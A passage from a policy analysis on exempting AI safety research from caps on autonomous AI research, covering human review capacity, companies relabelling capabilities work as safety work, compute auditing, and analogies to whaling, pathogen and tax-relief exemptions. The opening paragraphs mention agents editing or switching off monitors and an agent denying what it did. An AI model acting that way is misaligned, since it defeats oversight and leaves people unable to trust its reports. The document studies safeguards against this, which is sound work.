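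These cases bear on an exemption for research on monitoring, although the agents were not doing safety research and a handful of cases is weak evidence of how often such things happen. Editing a monitor is suspicious when an agent is copying ordinary code, but an agent whose job is to improve the monitor has good reasons to edit it, switch parts of it off and look for ways around it. A harmful change would therefore be much harder to spot in the logs. The denial also shows that a company can't rely on an agent's own account of what it did.

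An exemption could deal with much of this by requiring agents to work on a copy of the monitor and a person to approve any change to the one in use. The August experiment used a similar separation. Agents could train a model only after a monitor had approved their exact code, any edit required a new approval, and the operating system kept the hidden test data out of their reach. These precautions would slow the research only slightly, because agents could keep experimenting on the copy while they waited for approval.

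### How much people can review

A strict cap would count an agent's work as autonomous even if a person checked the results, because checking afterward is not close direction. An exemption could most easily cover this kind of research. *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (Africa, 2026) divides alignment research into four kinds, from carrying out a plan to deciding what the field should work on. The examples below follow that division, and the last column lists the minimum a careful reviewer would probably need to check.

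| Kind of work | Example | What a person would need to check |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying out a specified plan | Running a standard set of safety tests on a new model | The settings, the code and a sample of the raw results |
| Open-ended technical work | Finding a training method that reduces deception | The winning method, on tests the agents have never seen |
| Making a vague worry precise | Defining deception well enough to test for it | Whether the definition captures the worry |
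| Strategic judgement | Deciding how far to trust a model | The whole argument and the evidence behind it |

People can review the first kind of work, and much of the second, without repeating it. Reviewing the other two kinds properly takes nearly as much thought as doing the work. In March, Africa expected agents to do almost all of the first kind within 6 to 12 months. Africa thinks most research programmes are stuck on the third kind, and forecast that AI would make people perhaps twice as productive at it, with no dramatic change for 18 months. If this is right, an exemption would at first mainly speed up work that isn't the main obstacle.

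Even when agents do good work, the time researchers spend checking it limits how much automation can speed up safety research. If a project would take a researcher 40 hours and checking an agent's version takes four, the researcher can get through at most ten times as many projects, however fast the agents are. If checking takes 20 hours, the researcher can get through at most twice as many.

A clear score makes review much faster, because people can ignore attempts with low scores. Reading about all 1,601 attempts in the August experiment would take 400 hours at 15 minutes each. Spending a full day on the best method for each of the ten failures would take 80 hours. Wen and colleagues also found that understanding and checking the agents' solutions took them far less time than coming up with the ideas themselves would have. They expect this to change if companies keep rewarding agents for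 results alone, since the agents may arrive at methods that people can't follow.

Where there is no such score, a company can save time by checking most projects less carefully, but it will miss more errors. Suppose 20 researchers have 800 hours a week for review, and 5% of the agents' projects contain a serious error. A thorough review takes ten hours and catches 90% of these errors, while a quick one takes an hour and catches 30%. If the team reviews every project thoroughly, it can review 80 a week and misses an error about once every two and a half weeks. If it reviews a tenth of the projects thoroughly and the rest quickly, it can review about 420 a week but misses 13 or 14 errors in that time.

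Carlsmith suggests that the agents could keep working while people review the work as it comes out and step in only when they find a problem. But if agents finish 100 projects a week and people can review 80, there will be 200 unreviewed projects after ten weeks, and later work may already depend on mistakes in them. A company could let the agents build on unreviewed results but forbid anyone to use those results in a decision about a model's safety.

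Bowkis and colleagues propose a way to reduce the amount of research people must read. An agent would periodically carry out a few new studies designed to capture the findings of a large body of research. A second agent would see only the new studies and try to predict the original conclusions. The accuracy of its predictions would show how much the new studies had preserved. People would then have far fewer studies to check, but they would have to trust that the original conclusions were worth preserving.

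A regulator could also limit exempt research to the amount a company's staff can check to an agreed standard. In the earlier example, an exemption added about 43 units of safety knowledge by letting agents contribute six units a month instead of three. If people could check only four units of the agents' work a month, the exemption would add about 14, even if reviewing took no time away from their own research. In that case, hiring and training more reviewers could improve safety as much as allowing more automation.

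## Whether companies could exploit the exemption and what auditors could catch

Limiting exempt research to what people can check works only if the research a company reports as safety research is safety research. Under any cap, a company could cheat by hiding chips from auditors or paying another firm to do research for it. With a safety exemption, it could also mislabel capabilities research as safety research.

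### What a company gains by relabelling

Suppose agents may do a share *c* of a company's capabilities research, and safety research is fully exempt. The company passes off a fraction *m* of its capabilities research as safety research and lets agents do all of it. Agents may still do a share *c* of the remaining 1 − *m*, so the true autonomous share of capabilities research is

*m* + *c*(1 − *m*) = *c* + (1 − *c*)*m*

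The company in the earlier example relabelled 100 of its 900 capabilities tasks, or one ninth. Under a 30% cap, its true share is 0.3 + 0.7 × 1/9, or about 38%.

| Cap | 5% mislabelled | One ninth mislabelled | 25% mislabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.5% | 20% | 32.5% |
| 30% | 33.5% | 37.8% | 47.5% |
| 50% | 52.5% | 55.6% | 62.5% |

Mislabelling weakens strict caps the most. A company under a 10% cap can double its autonomous capabilities research by mislabelling one ninth of its total research as exempt. Under a 30% cap, it would have to mislabel 43% to double it, which would be much harder to hide.

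These figures assume that auditors catch none of the mislabelled tasks. If auditors caught four fifths of them before agents started work, the company under the 30% cap would reach only 31.6%.

Under a cap on computing power, each percentage point falsely labelled as safety research is an extra point for capabilities research. Under a waiting period, a false label lets a company use its newest model for capabilities research early, but the advantage ends when the waiting period does. Lifland and Dean (2026) rate computing caps as about as good as waiting periods or slightly better, and would ideally combine the two (*Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*). If safety research were exempt from both, a single false label could get a project around both limits.

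### False labels, padded projects and borrowed results

The simplest abuse is to describe a capabilities project as safety research. Somebody has to write the false description, and the project's code, data and results may contradict it. Colleagues who worked on the project will usually know that the description is false.

A company can also exploit the exemption with a project that addresses a real safety question. It makes the project much larger than the question requires because it expects the results to help its next model. An auditor who looks only for lies would miss this, since the researchers may be sincere while the managers who approve their budgets favour safety proposals with commercial value. Dean and Larsen warn that a company can misclassify capabilities computing "without explicit deception", because people adapt their work to whatever the rule measures.

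Finally, a company may do honest safety research and later use the results to make its models more capable. This breaks no rule unless the exemption restricts later use. A complete ban would prevent companies from using alignment methods in real models, which is the purpose of developing them. A regulator could deduct the gain from the company's capabilities allowance, as with any other spillover, but only if it could trace the gain to the exempt research.

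### How Dean and Larsen would audit computing power

Dean and Larsen's method starts with a log of everything a company's chips do, measured in GPU-hours (one hour's work by one AI chip). For each research job, the log records the owner, the type of chip, the time, the code, the data, which agent started the job, and what the job then started. When a model answers customers or staff, the log records the account, the model, the text processed, and whether the output feeds into training. It also keeps a transcript, unless the company has agreed not to retain the data. The log doesn't record whether the results of research jobs feed into training, so it is weakest at detecting borrowed results.

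The next step is to convert the hours into a common unit, such as hours on Nvidia's H100 chip. Suppose a company spends 150 hours on safety research using H100s and 100 hours on capabilities research using chips that are 2.5 times as fast. Capabilities research accounts for 40% of the raw hours but 62.5% of the computing. A company that reported raw hours could therefore make its capabilities research look smaller by running it on the fastest chips. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, warn that such technical ambiguities create loopholes in rules based on computing power. Dean and Larsen propose that companies publish their conversion ratios.

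AI systems and people then sort the jobs, counting any job with a positive effect on capabilities as capabilities work. They also estimate how much computing is idle, including spare chips, downtime and new equipment not yet in use. In Dean and Larsen's example of a company that is not pacing, 64% of computing goes to capabilities research, 4% to other research, 4% to monitors that check for misuse and 19% to customers, while 7% is idle. The remaining 2% serves customers but also produces training data for the company, so it counts as capabilities work and brings that total to 66%.

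Casper and colleagues also want accounting rules that don't discourage companies from reducing risk, and putting the monitors in a separate category fits that aim. If monitoring counted as capabilities work, a company could free up computing for research by monitoring its agents less.

Finally, the company publishes the totals and an outside auditor verifies them. Each report also describes about 30 non-capabilities projects, drawn at random in proportion to the computing they use, which gives readers another chance to catch false labels. If mislabelled projects use 10% of the computing in that category, the chance that at least one appears among 30 independent draws is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or 96%. If they use 2%, the chance is 45%.

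Readers still have to recognise a mislabelled project when it appears in the sample. If they spot one in five, the chance of exposing the company that mislabels 10% of its projects falls to 45% per report. With a report every two weeks, the company would almost certainly be caught within a year, but a single large mislabelled experiment could easily go undetected. The calculation assumes that readers have an independent chance of recognising each mislabelled project, but a company that learned to write convincing descriptions might fool them every time.

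### Why the basic method fails under pressure, and what 6% means

Dean and Larsen argue that their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would put companies under strong pressure to cheat. A company that only has to report its computing use gains little by lying. But if a company may use only 15% of its computing power for capabilities research, passing off another 3% as something else gives it a fifth more computing power for that research than the rule allows.

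According to Lifland, the auditor must check that the computing it can see is used as the company claims, and that the company isn't hiding any other computing. An exemption doesn't affect the second check, but it makes the first harder because the auditor has to distinguish exempt research from other internal research.

To strengthen the method, Dean and Larsen want companies to report through a channel that carries penalties for false statements. They would begin with the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires of frontier developers, then move to financial disclosures or a regulation with serious penalties. They also recommend that each report state that the company is not misclassifying capabilities work or using outside computing to get around the limit. A chief executive and board who are liable for that statement have reason to investigate before making it. Dean and Larsen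 accept that executives might still lie, or that staff might conspire without the executives' knowledge.

With additional auditing measures, they think they could "limit error to ~6%, even under significant adversarial pressure". They don't specify in their summary what the 6% is a percentage of, and this matters a great deal for a safety exemption.

If the margin of error means 6% of all the company's computing, it could exceed the whole safety category, since non-capabilities research uses only 4% of computing in their example without pacing. With pacing, that share grows to 11%, and the company could mislabel more than half of this research without exceeding the margin. Under a 15% cap, six extra points would bring capabilities research to 21%. On Gan's assumption that research speed rises with the square root of computing, capabilities research would go about 18% faster than intended.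 Under a 5% cap, as in the AI Futures Project's August example, the same six points would make it 48% faster.

If the 6% is instead relative to the size of each category, the problem nearly disappears. An 11% safety category would be off by about two thirds of a percentage point, and a 15% capabilities allowance could turn out to be 15.9%, making research about 3% faster.

The 6% may also include hidden chips and outside computing, which the exemption would not cause. A government using the method to enforce an exemption would therefore need a separate error rate for distinguishing safety research from capabilities research, measured as a share of the safety category.

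### What today's accounts can show

The best available figure for a real safety category comes from Anthropic. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports the company's estimate that about 6% of its research computing went to safety between 13 and 20 July. The estimate relies on best-effort labels for a single week, so one large training run or a burst of testing could have changed it considerably. Non-capabilities research also makes up about 6% of research computing in Dean and Larsen's example without pacing (the 4% of all computing in the calculation above).

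Anthropic also estimated that AI-driven research used about 12% of its research computing that week, a different measure from the 26% of research and development work that its AI systems completed autonomously in August. The company could therefore look close to a 30% cap or far below it, depending on whether the cap counted work or computing. Neither figure shows what share of the safety research Anthropic's agents did on their own, which a regulator overseeing an exemption would most want to know.

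Gan quotes a company filing that describes Anthropic's computing as "a single, fungible pool", which the company directs among research, model development, customers and internal use. This is a sensible way to run expensive chips, but it means there is no separate safety data centre for an auditor to inspect. The same chip may test a monitor in the morning and train a new model in the afternoon, so the auditor has to rely on the label attached to each job.

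According to Gan, one leading company's 2026 accounts show that at least 73% of its computing spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. Auditors can verify customer use relatively easily from bills and account records. Internal work, where the exemption would apply, is harder to verify.

Companies have begun to give outside experts access to internal information, but the companies set the terms. Anthropic gave METR a high level of access to assess how much AI was speeding up its research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose which important evidence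 it could not discuss.

Redaction is less of a problem for a regulator than for the public, since a regulator could require the full evidence. But METR also reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to interpret it. A regulator would need clearer evidence to fine a company for relabelling.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of assurance, from an audit of a system over a limited period to continuous checking designed to withstand deception. It finds that even the best current outside assessments lack important features that are standard in older industries. An exemption under a strict cap would need close to the highest level of assurance, because the company would have a reason to mislabel its work and thousands of jobs it could mislabel.

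### Auditors and whistleblowers

Embedded auditors would help most with padded projects. Someone who attends planning meetings can ask why a safety experiment needs 50 times as much computing as the last one, while someone who sees only the published totals wouldn't know to ask. Anthropic plans to give its evaluators access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. But auditors who spend years inside a company may come to see its projects as its managers do, so a government might rotate the auditors and have a second organisation recheck a sample of their decisions.

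Whistleblowers can help auditors know where to look. The AI Futures Project thinks that if the government imposed harsh penalties, interviewing and protecting whistleblowers might be enough on its own to verify how a company divides its computing between customers and internal work. Whistleblowers are well suited to exposing false labels because false labeling requires cooperation. If 20 people know about a false label and each has an independent 5% chance of reporting it, there is a 64% chance that at least one of them will.

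Automation could weaken this protection. Chan and colleagues write in their measurement paper that companies may employ fewer researchers as AI takes over the work, leaving decisions to a handful of people. If only three people know, the chance of a report falls to 14%. But Chan and colleagues also note that AI systems leave far more extensive records than people do, including logs and written reasoning. Auditors who could search these records might make up for some of the missing witnesses, provided the company could not alter the records.

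Chan and colleagues also suggest that governments confidentially collect data on how companies allocate their computing power, perhaps publishing only industry-wide totals. Companies might then report more frankly and in more detail. But rivals and outside researchers could not compare one company's classifications with another's, so the government would need enough experts to make those comparisons itself.

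### Ceilings, penalties and withdrawal

A ceiling on exempt work limits the damage even if auditors miss everything. If a company has *C* capabilities tasks and may run at most *E* exempt tasks, the true autonomous share of its capabilities research cannot exceed *c* + (1 − *c*)*E*/*C*, where *c* is the cap. With 900 capabilities tasks, a 30% cap and a ceiling of 100 exempt tasks, the worst case is again about 38%. To reach it, the company would have to use all 100 exempt tasks for capabilities research, and even a casual inspection should reveal that none of them was real safety research.

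A ceiling also stops genuine safety research from growing beyond it. Allowing the company to run 450 exempt tasks would raise the worst case to 65%. A regulator could start with a low ceiling and raise it for companies whose audits went well, which would reward good record-keeping as well as careful labelling.

Fines have to be large because auditors will miss many violations. The company in the earlier example could make $20 million by keeping a new training method secret. If it had a one in four chance of being caught, a fine would have to exceed $80 million to make cheating unprofitable. SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million for a violation, so a company fined once would still be $19 million ahead. Treating every false fortnightly report as a separate violation would raise the maximum to only $26 million a year.

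Reducing the company's future capabilities allowance would take away the same thing it gained, which is autonomous capabilities work. The company in the task example relabelled 100 tasks and so ran 340 capabilities tasks autonomously instead of 270, a gain of 70. If auditors catch one such violation in three, they would have to deduct at least 210 tasks from a later allowance to remove the expected gain. That penalty is severe, at more than three quarters of a month's allowance, but it is easier to calculate than the commercial value of a research result.

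Withdrawing the exemption from a company that abuses it may be a weak punishment. If the company used the exemption mainly for relabelling, it loses a loophole that auditors have already found, while its real safety team has to return to slower methods. A regulator would also hesitate to stop useful safety research, and the company would know that. Withdrawal is more useful for protecting the cap once other penalties have failed. The AI Futures Project and Westover and Sheffield suggest dropping the exemption for everyone as a fallback, but this would punish honest companies too.

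### Whether these remedies are enough

The first argument that these safeguards are enough is that serious cheating would take a lot of computing power. The United Nations brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that computing power is measurable and concentrated in a few companies, and says its amount and allocation can be verified now or in the near future. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) likewise says that governments can constrain frontier AI development in ways that outsiders can independently audit. To gain much from false labels, a company would have to mislabel large projects repeatedly, in front of embedded auditors and its own staff, and sign a report saying it had not.

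The remedies also don't have to catch all the cheating. Under Gan's square-root assumption, if two percentage points of computing slip past a 15% cap, research goes about 6% faster than intended, which leaves most of the slowdown intact. A low ceiling would limit the gain even for a company that fooled every auditor. If a government rejected the exemption to prevent this small amount of cheating, it would lose a large amount of safety research.

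Sceptics can reply that the most likely abuse is also the hardest to prove. A padded project has a real safety purpose, its staff have nothing to confess, and the company has the resources to dispute every case. The AI Futures Project warns of similar pressure on people who assess the risks of AI models, and thinks it is difficult to build an institution that can resist it. Auditors who concentrate on the largest computing jobs may also miss valuable work that uses little computing power, such as better instructions for research agents.

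There is also little experience to go on. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) complains that nobody knows what pacing would mean in practice and that the available mechanisms are flawed. He still expects governments to try it, and wants people to develop enforcement methods now so that policymakers don't choose a bad one later. Dean and Larsen published their proposal quickly because they thought the matter was urgent, and say they are "not very confident in any given detail" of it.

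The sceptics' argument is strongest when the cap is very strict and the exemption has no ceiling. If the cap is 5% of computing, two percentage points that auditors miss make research 18% faster instead of 6%, and a safety category five times the size of the capabilities allowance is easily large enough to contain them. With a looser cap and a low ceiling, the remedies seem adequate against false labels and tolerable against padding. They do little about borrowed results, which a regulator would have to treat as spillover.

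A government could test much of this before relying on it. It could ask companies to plant capabilities projects among their exempt research, without telling the auditors which ones, and count how many the auditors found. Finding 80 out of 100 would support the four-fifths detection rate assumed earlier, but only for projects as well disguised as the planted ones. The planted projects should therefore include padded ones, designed by researchers who know what would get past the auditors.

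## What happened when other rules exempted favoured research

Planted projects could show how well auditors spot false labels, but not how companies behave once an exemption is worth money to them. Three older rules give some idea of that. An international convention restricts whaling but lets governments permit the killing of whales for science. For several years, US rules on dangerous pathogens exempted some surveillance and vaccine work from an extra review. China cuts taxes for firms that spend enough on research. This is a reward rather than an exemption from a limit, but it gives firms a similar reason to relabel other spending as research.

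These cases are well documented largely because people fought over them, so they are poor evidence of how often research exemptions fail. They are more useful for showing how an exemption can go wrong and what a government can do about it.

### Whales killed for science

Members of the 1946 International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling agreed in the 1980s to stop commercial whaling, but Article VIII exempts whales killed "for purposes of scientific research". The whalers' own government grants the permit, decides how many whales they may kill and sets any other conditions. It must report the permit to the International Whaling Commission but doesn't need the commission's consent. The convention requires permit holders to process the carcasses as far as practicable, so exempt research produces meat that they can sell.

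Japan began killing whales in the Antarctic under such permits in 1987. A second phase, JARPA II, began in 2005 and planned to kill about 850 minke whales, 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks a season. Australia took Japan to the International Court of Justice in May 2010, arguing that the programme was large-scale commercial whaling "masked as a scientific research programme" (IISD 2014). According to ASIL's *Australia v. Japan*, Japan replied that Article VIII whaling fell wholly outside the convention and that the Court had no power to judge its permits. If the Court had accepted this, any government could have exempted its own whalers by calling their work research.

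In *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014), the International Court of Justice declined to define scientific research and did not adopt Australia's four proposed criteria. It accepted that the activities in Japan's JARPA II whaling programme could broadly be called scientific research. But it treated the words "for purposes of" as a separate requirement, and asked whether the programme's design and implementation were reasonable in relation to its stated aims. The judges could answer that from the research plan and catch records, without determining Japanese officials' private motives.

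Several things counted against Japan. Australia and others had shown that researchers could get much of the same information by satellite-tagging whales, photographing them and taking small tissue samples, according to the Australian Antarctic Program's *The laws of whaling*. Japan had done little to find out whether such methods could replace some of the killing. The programme had no end date and cooperated little with other research institutions. It had killed about 3,600 minke whales, but Japan could point to only two peer-reviewed papers.

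Japan's whalers took 103 minke whales in the 2012–13 season, far below the target of 850, and they never took a humpback. Japan said the smaller catches still gave useful results, which suggested that the targets had been larger than the research required.

The International Court of Justice ruled for Australia by twelve votes to four. It found that Japan's permits did not qualify for the exemption and ordered Japan to revoke them. The judgment did not change Article VIII, so governments could still decide for themselves whether their own research qualified, until another country sued. Japan began a smaller research programme in the Antarctic in 2015, then left the convention in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters.

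A company that classifies its own AI research is in much the same position as a government that issues its own whaling permits. The Court's test would help catch padded projects, which a simple purpose test tends to miss because the researchers may be sincere. Suppose a company reserves 50,000 GPU-hours to test a monitor, answers the question with 5,000 and spends the rest training models to write code. An auditor could find that the project's design did not fit its aim without accusing anyone of lying. The test would do less to stop a company from using safety results to train a more capable model. The Court held that selling whale meat to fund research did not in itself disqualify a permit, and a well-designed safety project would likewise pass even if the company later used its results this way.

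Whaling is also far easier to observe than AI research. Japan published its research plan and reported its catches, and activists followed the fleet at sea. Even so, the case took nearly four years from application to judgment, and by then Japan had been whaling in the Antarctic under research permits for 27 years. A team of AI agents can finish a substantial project in less than a week, inside a data centre where nobody outside the company can track their work.

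### Surveillance and vaccine work on dangerous pathogens

In October 2014, the US government stopped funding certain experiments that made influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or easier to spread through the air among mammals. It asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a committee of outside experts, how to oversee such work. NSABB concluded in 2016 that only a small subset was risky enough to need additional review. In January 2017, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued *Recommended Policy Guidance for Departmental Development of Review Mechanisms*, which allowed agencies to resume funding once they had a suitable review procedure.

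The health department, HHS, adopted its *Framework for Guiding Funding Decisions about Proposed Research* (2017) that December. It required a department-level review of projects likely to create, transfer or use an "enhanced potential pandemic pathogen". This meant a pathogen that somebody had made more transmissible or virulent, and that was likely to spread uncontrollably and cause serious illness or death. Under both documents, a pathogen did not count as enhanced if scientists had modified it in this way during surveillance, or while developing or producing a vaccine. The same virus could therefore need a review in one laboratory and not in another, depending on why each one had made it.

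Neither document gives a reason alongside the exclusion, but there is a clear practical case for it. Surveillance mostly means collecting and sequencing samples, and vaccine makers need fast-growing strains. Health officials want both kinds of work done quickly during an outbreak. The exclusion also fitted NSABB's view that most research of this kind did not need extra oversight.

The agency considering a grant decided whether to refer the project for review. By January 2023, agencies had referred only three projects, according to a draft report by NSABB (2023). Reviewers approved two with changes and part of the third, and the funding agency then redirected the third's money to other approaches. Three referrals in five years might mean that such research was rare or that agencies referred too little of it. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), a report by Congress's auditors, found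 the policy unclear about how HHS reviewed and approved proposals.

NSABB's *Preliminary Draft Findings & Recommendations* (2022) objected to the exclusions on principle, arguing that reviewers should ask whether an activity could produce a dangerous pathogen, whatever the context. The review already weighed benefits, including whether a project was critical to public health, so an important vaccine project could pass on its merits. Excluding such a project beforehand assumed that it would pass. The draft instead proposed a faster review for urgent work.

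Virologists protested when the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) met in January 2023. According to the minutes, Seema Lakdawala of Emory University warned that avian influenza was already overtaxing surveillance systems and that more review would impede them. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins said that reviewers would need an unrealistic amount of knowledge to predict which pathogens would spread. Even a board member, Mark Denison, complained that the draft confused surveillance and vaccine work with deliberately making pathogens more dangerous, and that it had no way to clear harmless projects quickly. The board nevertheless voted unanimously to accept the report with modifications, including its recommendation to remove "blanket exclusions".

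Neither the 2022 draft nor the minutes mentions a laboratory that had used the exclusions to escape review. The case differs from the whaling dispute in that the advisers wanted to close a gap in the rule before they had evidence that anyone was exploiting it.

The US government narrowed the exclusions and then dropped them. The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) said that surveillance and vaccine work was "typically" outside the strictest category, because it doesn't usually make a pathogen more transmissible or virulent. This exclusion covered surveillance only if nobody had modified the pathogen to enhance it, and researchers had to watch for unexpected results. In an emergency, a department head could suspend the oversight rules for a particular pathogen for 180 days at a time.

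The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaced those rules in July and has no exclusion for surveillance or vaccines. It lists seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen more transmissible or resistant to treatment. Federal agencies may not fund research that seeks or achieves one of them, or has a substantial risk of doing so, if it could seriously harm society. If a project could *potentially* have such an outcome, an independent body must review it before an agency can fund it. According to a footnote, reviewers should weigh a project's contribution to vaccines and treatments against the possible harm, so the favoured purpose still counts in the review but no longer exempts a project from it.

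The reviewers should normally finish within 90 days, or within 30 for urgent work. Researchers must state in writing whether their project falls into a restricted category, and the independent body may audit up to a quarter of the statements in which they say it doesn't. At that maximum rate, a laboratory that made one false statement would have a 25% chance of having it audited, and a laboratory that made five would have a 76% chance of having at least one of them audited. An institution can lose its federal life-sciences funding for up to five years over a false statement.

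It is too early to tell how well this works. Agencies have until January 2027 to issue their own guidance, and an earlier suspension of funding for potentially dangerous projects continues until that guidance and the review body are in place. The new rules still depend on predictions, because a project has the "potential" for a dangerous outcome if relevant experts would expect it with a non-trivial likelihood. A similar test of expected effects would be hard to apply to AI research.

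Monitoring and alignment research, like surveillance and vaccines, have a claim to special treatment because people need them to defend against the danger the rule addresses. But a government that funds research can require a written proposal before work starts, and can withhold the money. AI companies fund their own research, and their agents may start thousands of jobs a month. The 2026 policy has much less force over privately funded research, and says that stopping all of the most dangerous work would take a new law.

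Outsiders also see less of pathogen research than of whaling. CIDRAP's *GAO calls for greater transparency on high-risk pathogen research* reports that HHS does not routinely publicly share key details about these projects' risks and the precautions against them. Some secrecy is unavoidable, because details that help outsiders judge an experiment may also help someone repeat it. Research on how to defeat AI safeguards has the same problem.

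### Chinese firms that relabelled spending as research

The best numbers on relabelling come from InnoCom, a Chinese tax programme. A firm pays corporate income tax at 15% instead of 25% if its research spending exceeds a set share of its sales. A 2008 reform set that share at 6% for small firms (lowered to 5% in 2016), 4% for medium-sized firms and 3% for large ones. Firms report their own research spending, and officials decide whether they qualify.

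The sharp threshold strongly tempts firms to relabel other costs as research. A large firm with sales of 1,000 million yuan, research spending of 25 million and a taxable profit of 60 million would need another 5 million of research to reach 3%. If it really spent the money, its profit would fall to 55 million and its tax from 15 million to 8.25 million, leaving it 1.75 million better off. If it relabelled 5 million of office costs as research, it would spend nothing extra and save 6 million in tax.

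The economists Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, used tax records to work out how many firms did more research and how many relabelled other spending as research. They found many firms just above the research-spending thresholds for the tax cut and unusually few just below. Either response could produce this pattern, so they also looked at the firms' other administrative costs, which dropped abruptly at the same thresholds. The drop suggests that some firms had moved office costs into the research column, because a firm that had only expanded its research would have no reason to cut office costs at exactly that point. The economists then fitted a model in which firms choose how much research to do and how much spending to relabel, given the tax saving and the cost of each.

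Chen and colleagues estimated that relabelling made up 24.2% of reported research spending. In the 2019 revision of their working paper, they attributed 30% of the *increase* in reported research to relabelling. On that estimate, a firm that reported an extra 10 million yuan of research had typically done about 7 million more. The real research was useful too, since they estimated in the published study that doubling a firm's research would raise its productivity by 9%. Juan Carlos Suárez Serrato, one of the economists, told The Duke Chronicle (2018) that firms were "gaming the system a little bit".

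The same degree of gaming could matter more under a strict autonomy cap. Under the AI Futures Project's August shares, a company uses 25% of its computing power for safety research and 5% for capabilities research. If 24.2% of the safety research were really capabilities research, the company would have another six percentage points for capabilities, more than doubling the 5% the rule allows. On Gan's square-root assumption, its capabilities research would go about 49% faster than intended. With the shares from Dean and Larsen's pacing example, 11% for safety and 15% for capabilities, it would go about 9% faster. AI companies might relabel less than the Chinese firms because auditors would watch them more closely, or more because they had more to gain. These figures therefore only illustrate how much the effect depends on the design of the cap.

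A tax threshold works more like a safety compute floor than an exemption. A Chinese firm gains nothing from relabelling more than it needs to reach the threshold, and a company under a 25% floor would gain little from reporting 30%. Under an exemption with no ceiling, each relabelled project brings a further benefit. A regulator that combined an exemption with a floor should therefore look for small amounts of false labelling at companies just above the floor, and larger amounts wherever the cap on capabilities research is tight.

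The study also shows that outsiders can estimate how much relabelling occurs without proving any individual case, but the method needs many firms. There are too few leading AI companies to reveal a cluster just above a threshold. The drop in other costs is a more promising clue, because an auditor can look for it within one company. If reported safety research jumps from 6% to 12% of research computing in the month an exemption begins, and reported capabilities research falls by the same amount while the code, data and staff stay the same, the company has probably just relabelled existing work. The auditor needs reliable figures from before the exemption starts to make this comparison.

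### What outsiders can count and what they must judge

The table sets out which facts an outsider could establish in each case, and which question those facts left open.

| Rule | What an outsider could establish | What remained in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Whaling permits | The planned and actual catch, and the published science | Whether the research needed so many whales |
| Pathogen exclusions | For federal reviewers, the contents of each proposal | Whether an experiment could produce a dangerous pathogen |
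| Tax relief | For officials, each firm's reported spending by category | Whether a particular expense was research |
| Safety exemption | For auditors with full access, every computing job and what it ran | Whether a project was for safety and how much it advanced capabilities |

An auditor with full access to an AI company's logs would know more about each project than the Court knew about Japan's whaling, but anyone without access would know almost nothing. A safety exemption therefore depends on inspection rights far more than the whaling exemption did. Inspection would still leave open the hardest question, which is the purpose of the research. In the whaling case, the dispute was over why Japan killed whales, even though everyone knew roughly how many it had killed.

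The Court could compare Japan's catches with its stated aims and sample sizes because Japan had written them down in advance. A regulator could likewise require a written plan before exempting a large safety project, stating the question, the method, the computing power it should need and the result that would end it. Agents could draft such a plan in minutes. It would also speed up later judgements, because an auditor could start with the projects that had departed furthest from their plans. Requiring outside approval before each project, as the 2026 pathogen policy does for potentially dangerous work, would be much too slow for most AI research if even an urgent review took 30 days.

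The pathogen rules suggest a way to handle the riskiest safety projects, such as training a model to defeat monitors. An exemption could leave those projects out, and a reviewer could weigh their value to safety case by case. The virologists' objections apply here too. If the reviewers are too few or too slow, they will hold back research that includes work on the defences people most need. The legislature should also expect to get the boundary wrong at first. NSABB recommended ending the pathogen rules' exclusions in January 2023, but the policy that first narrowed them was not due to take effect until May 2025.

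Most of the extra research in the tax study was real, which is the best reason not to reject an exemption merely because some companies will abuse it. But a government should tolerate less relabelling under a safety exemption than it might in a tax programme, because an AI company that relabels capabilities research as safety research speeds up the work the cap is meant to slow. When a Chinese firm relabelled its office costs as research, the treasury lost money but the amount of research did not change.
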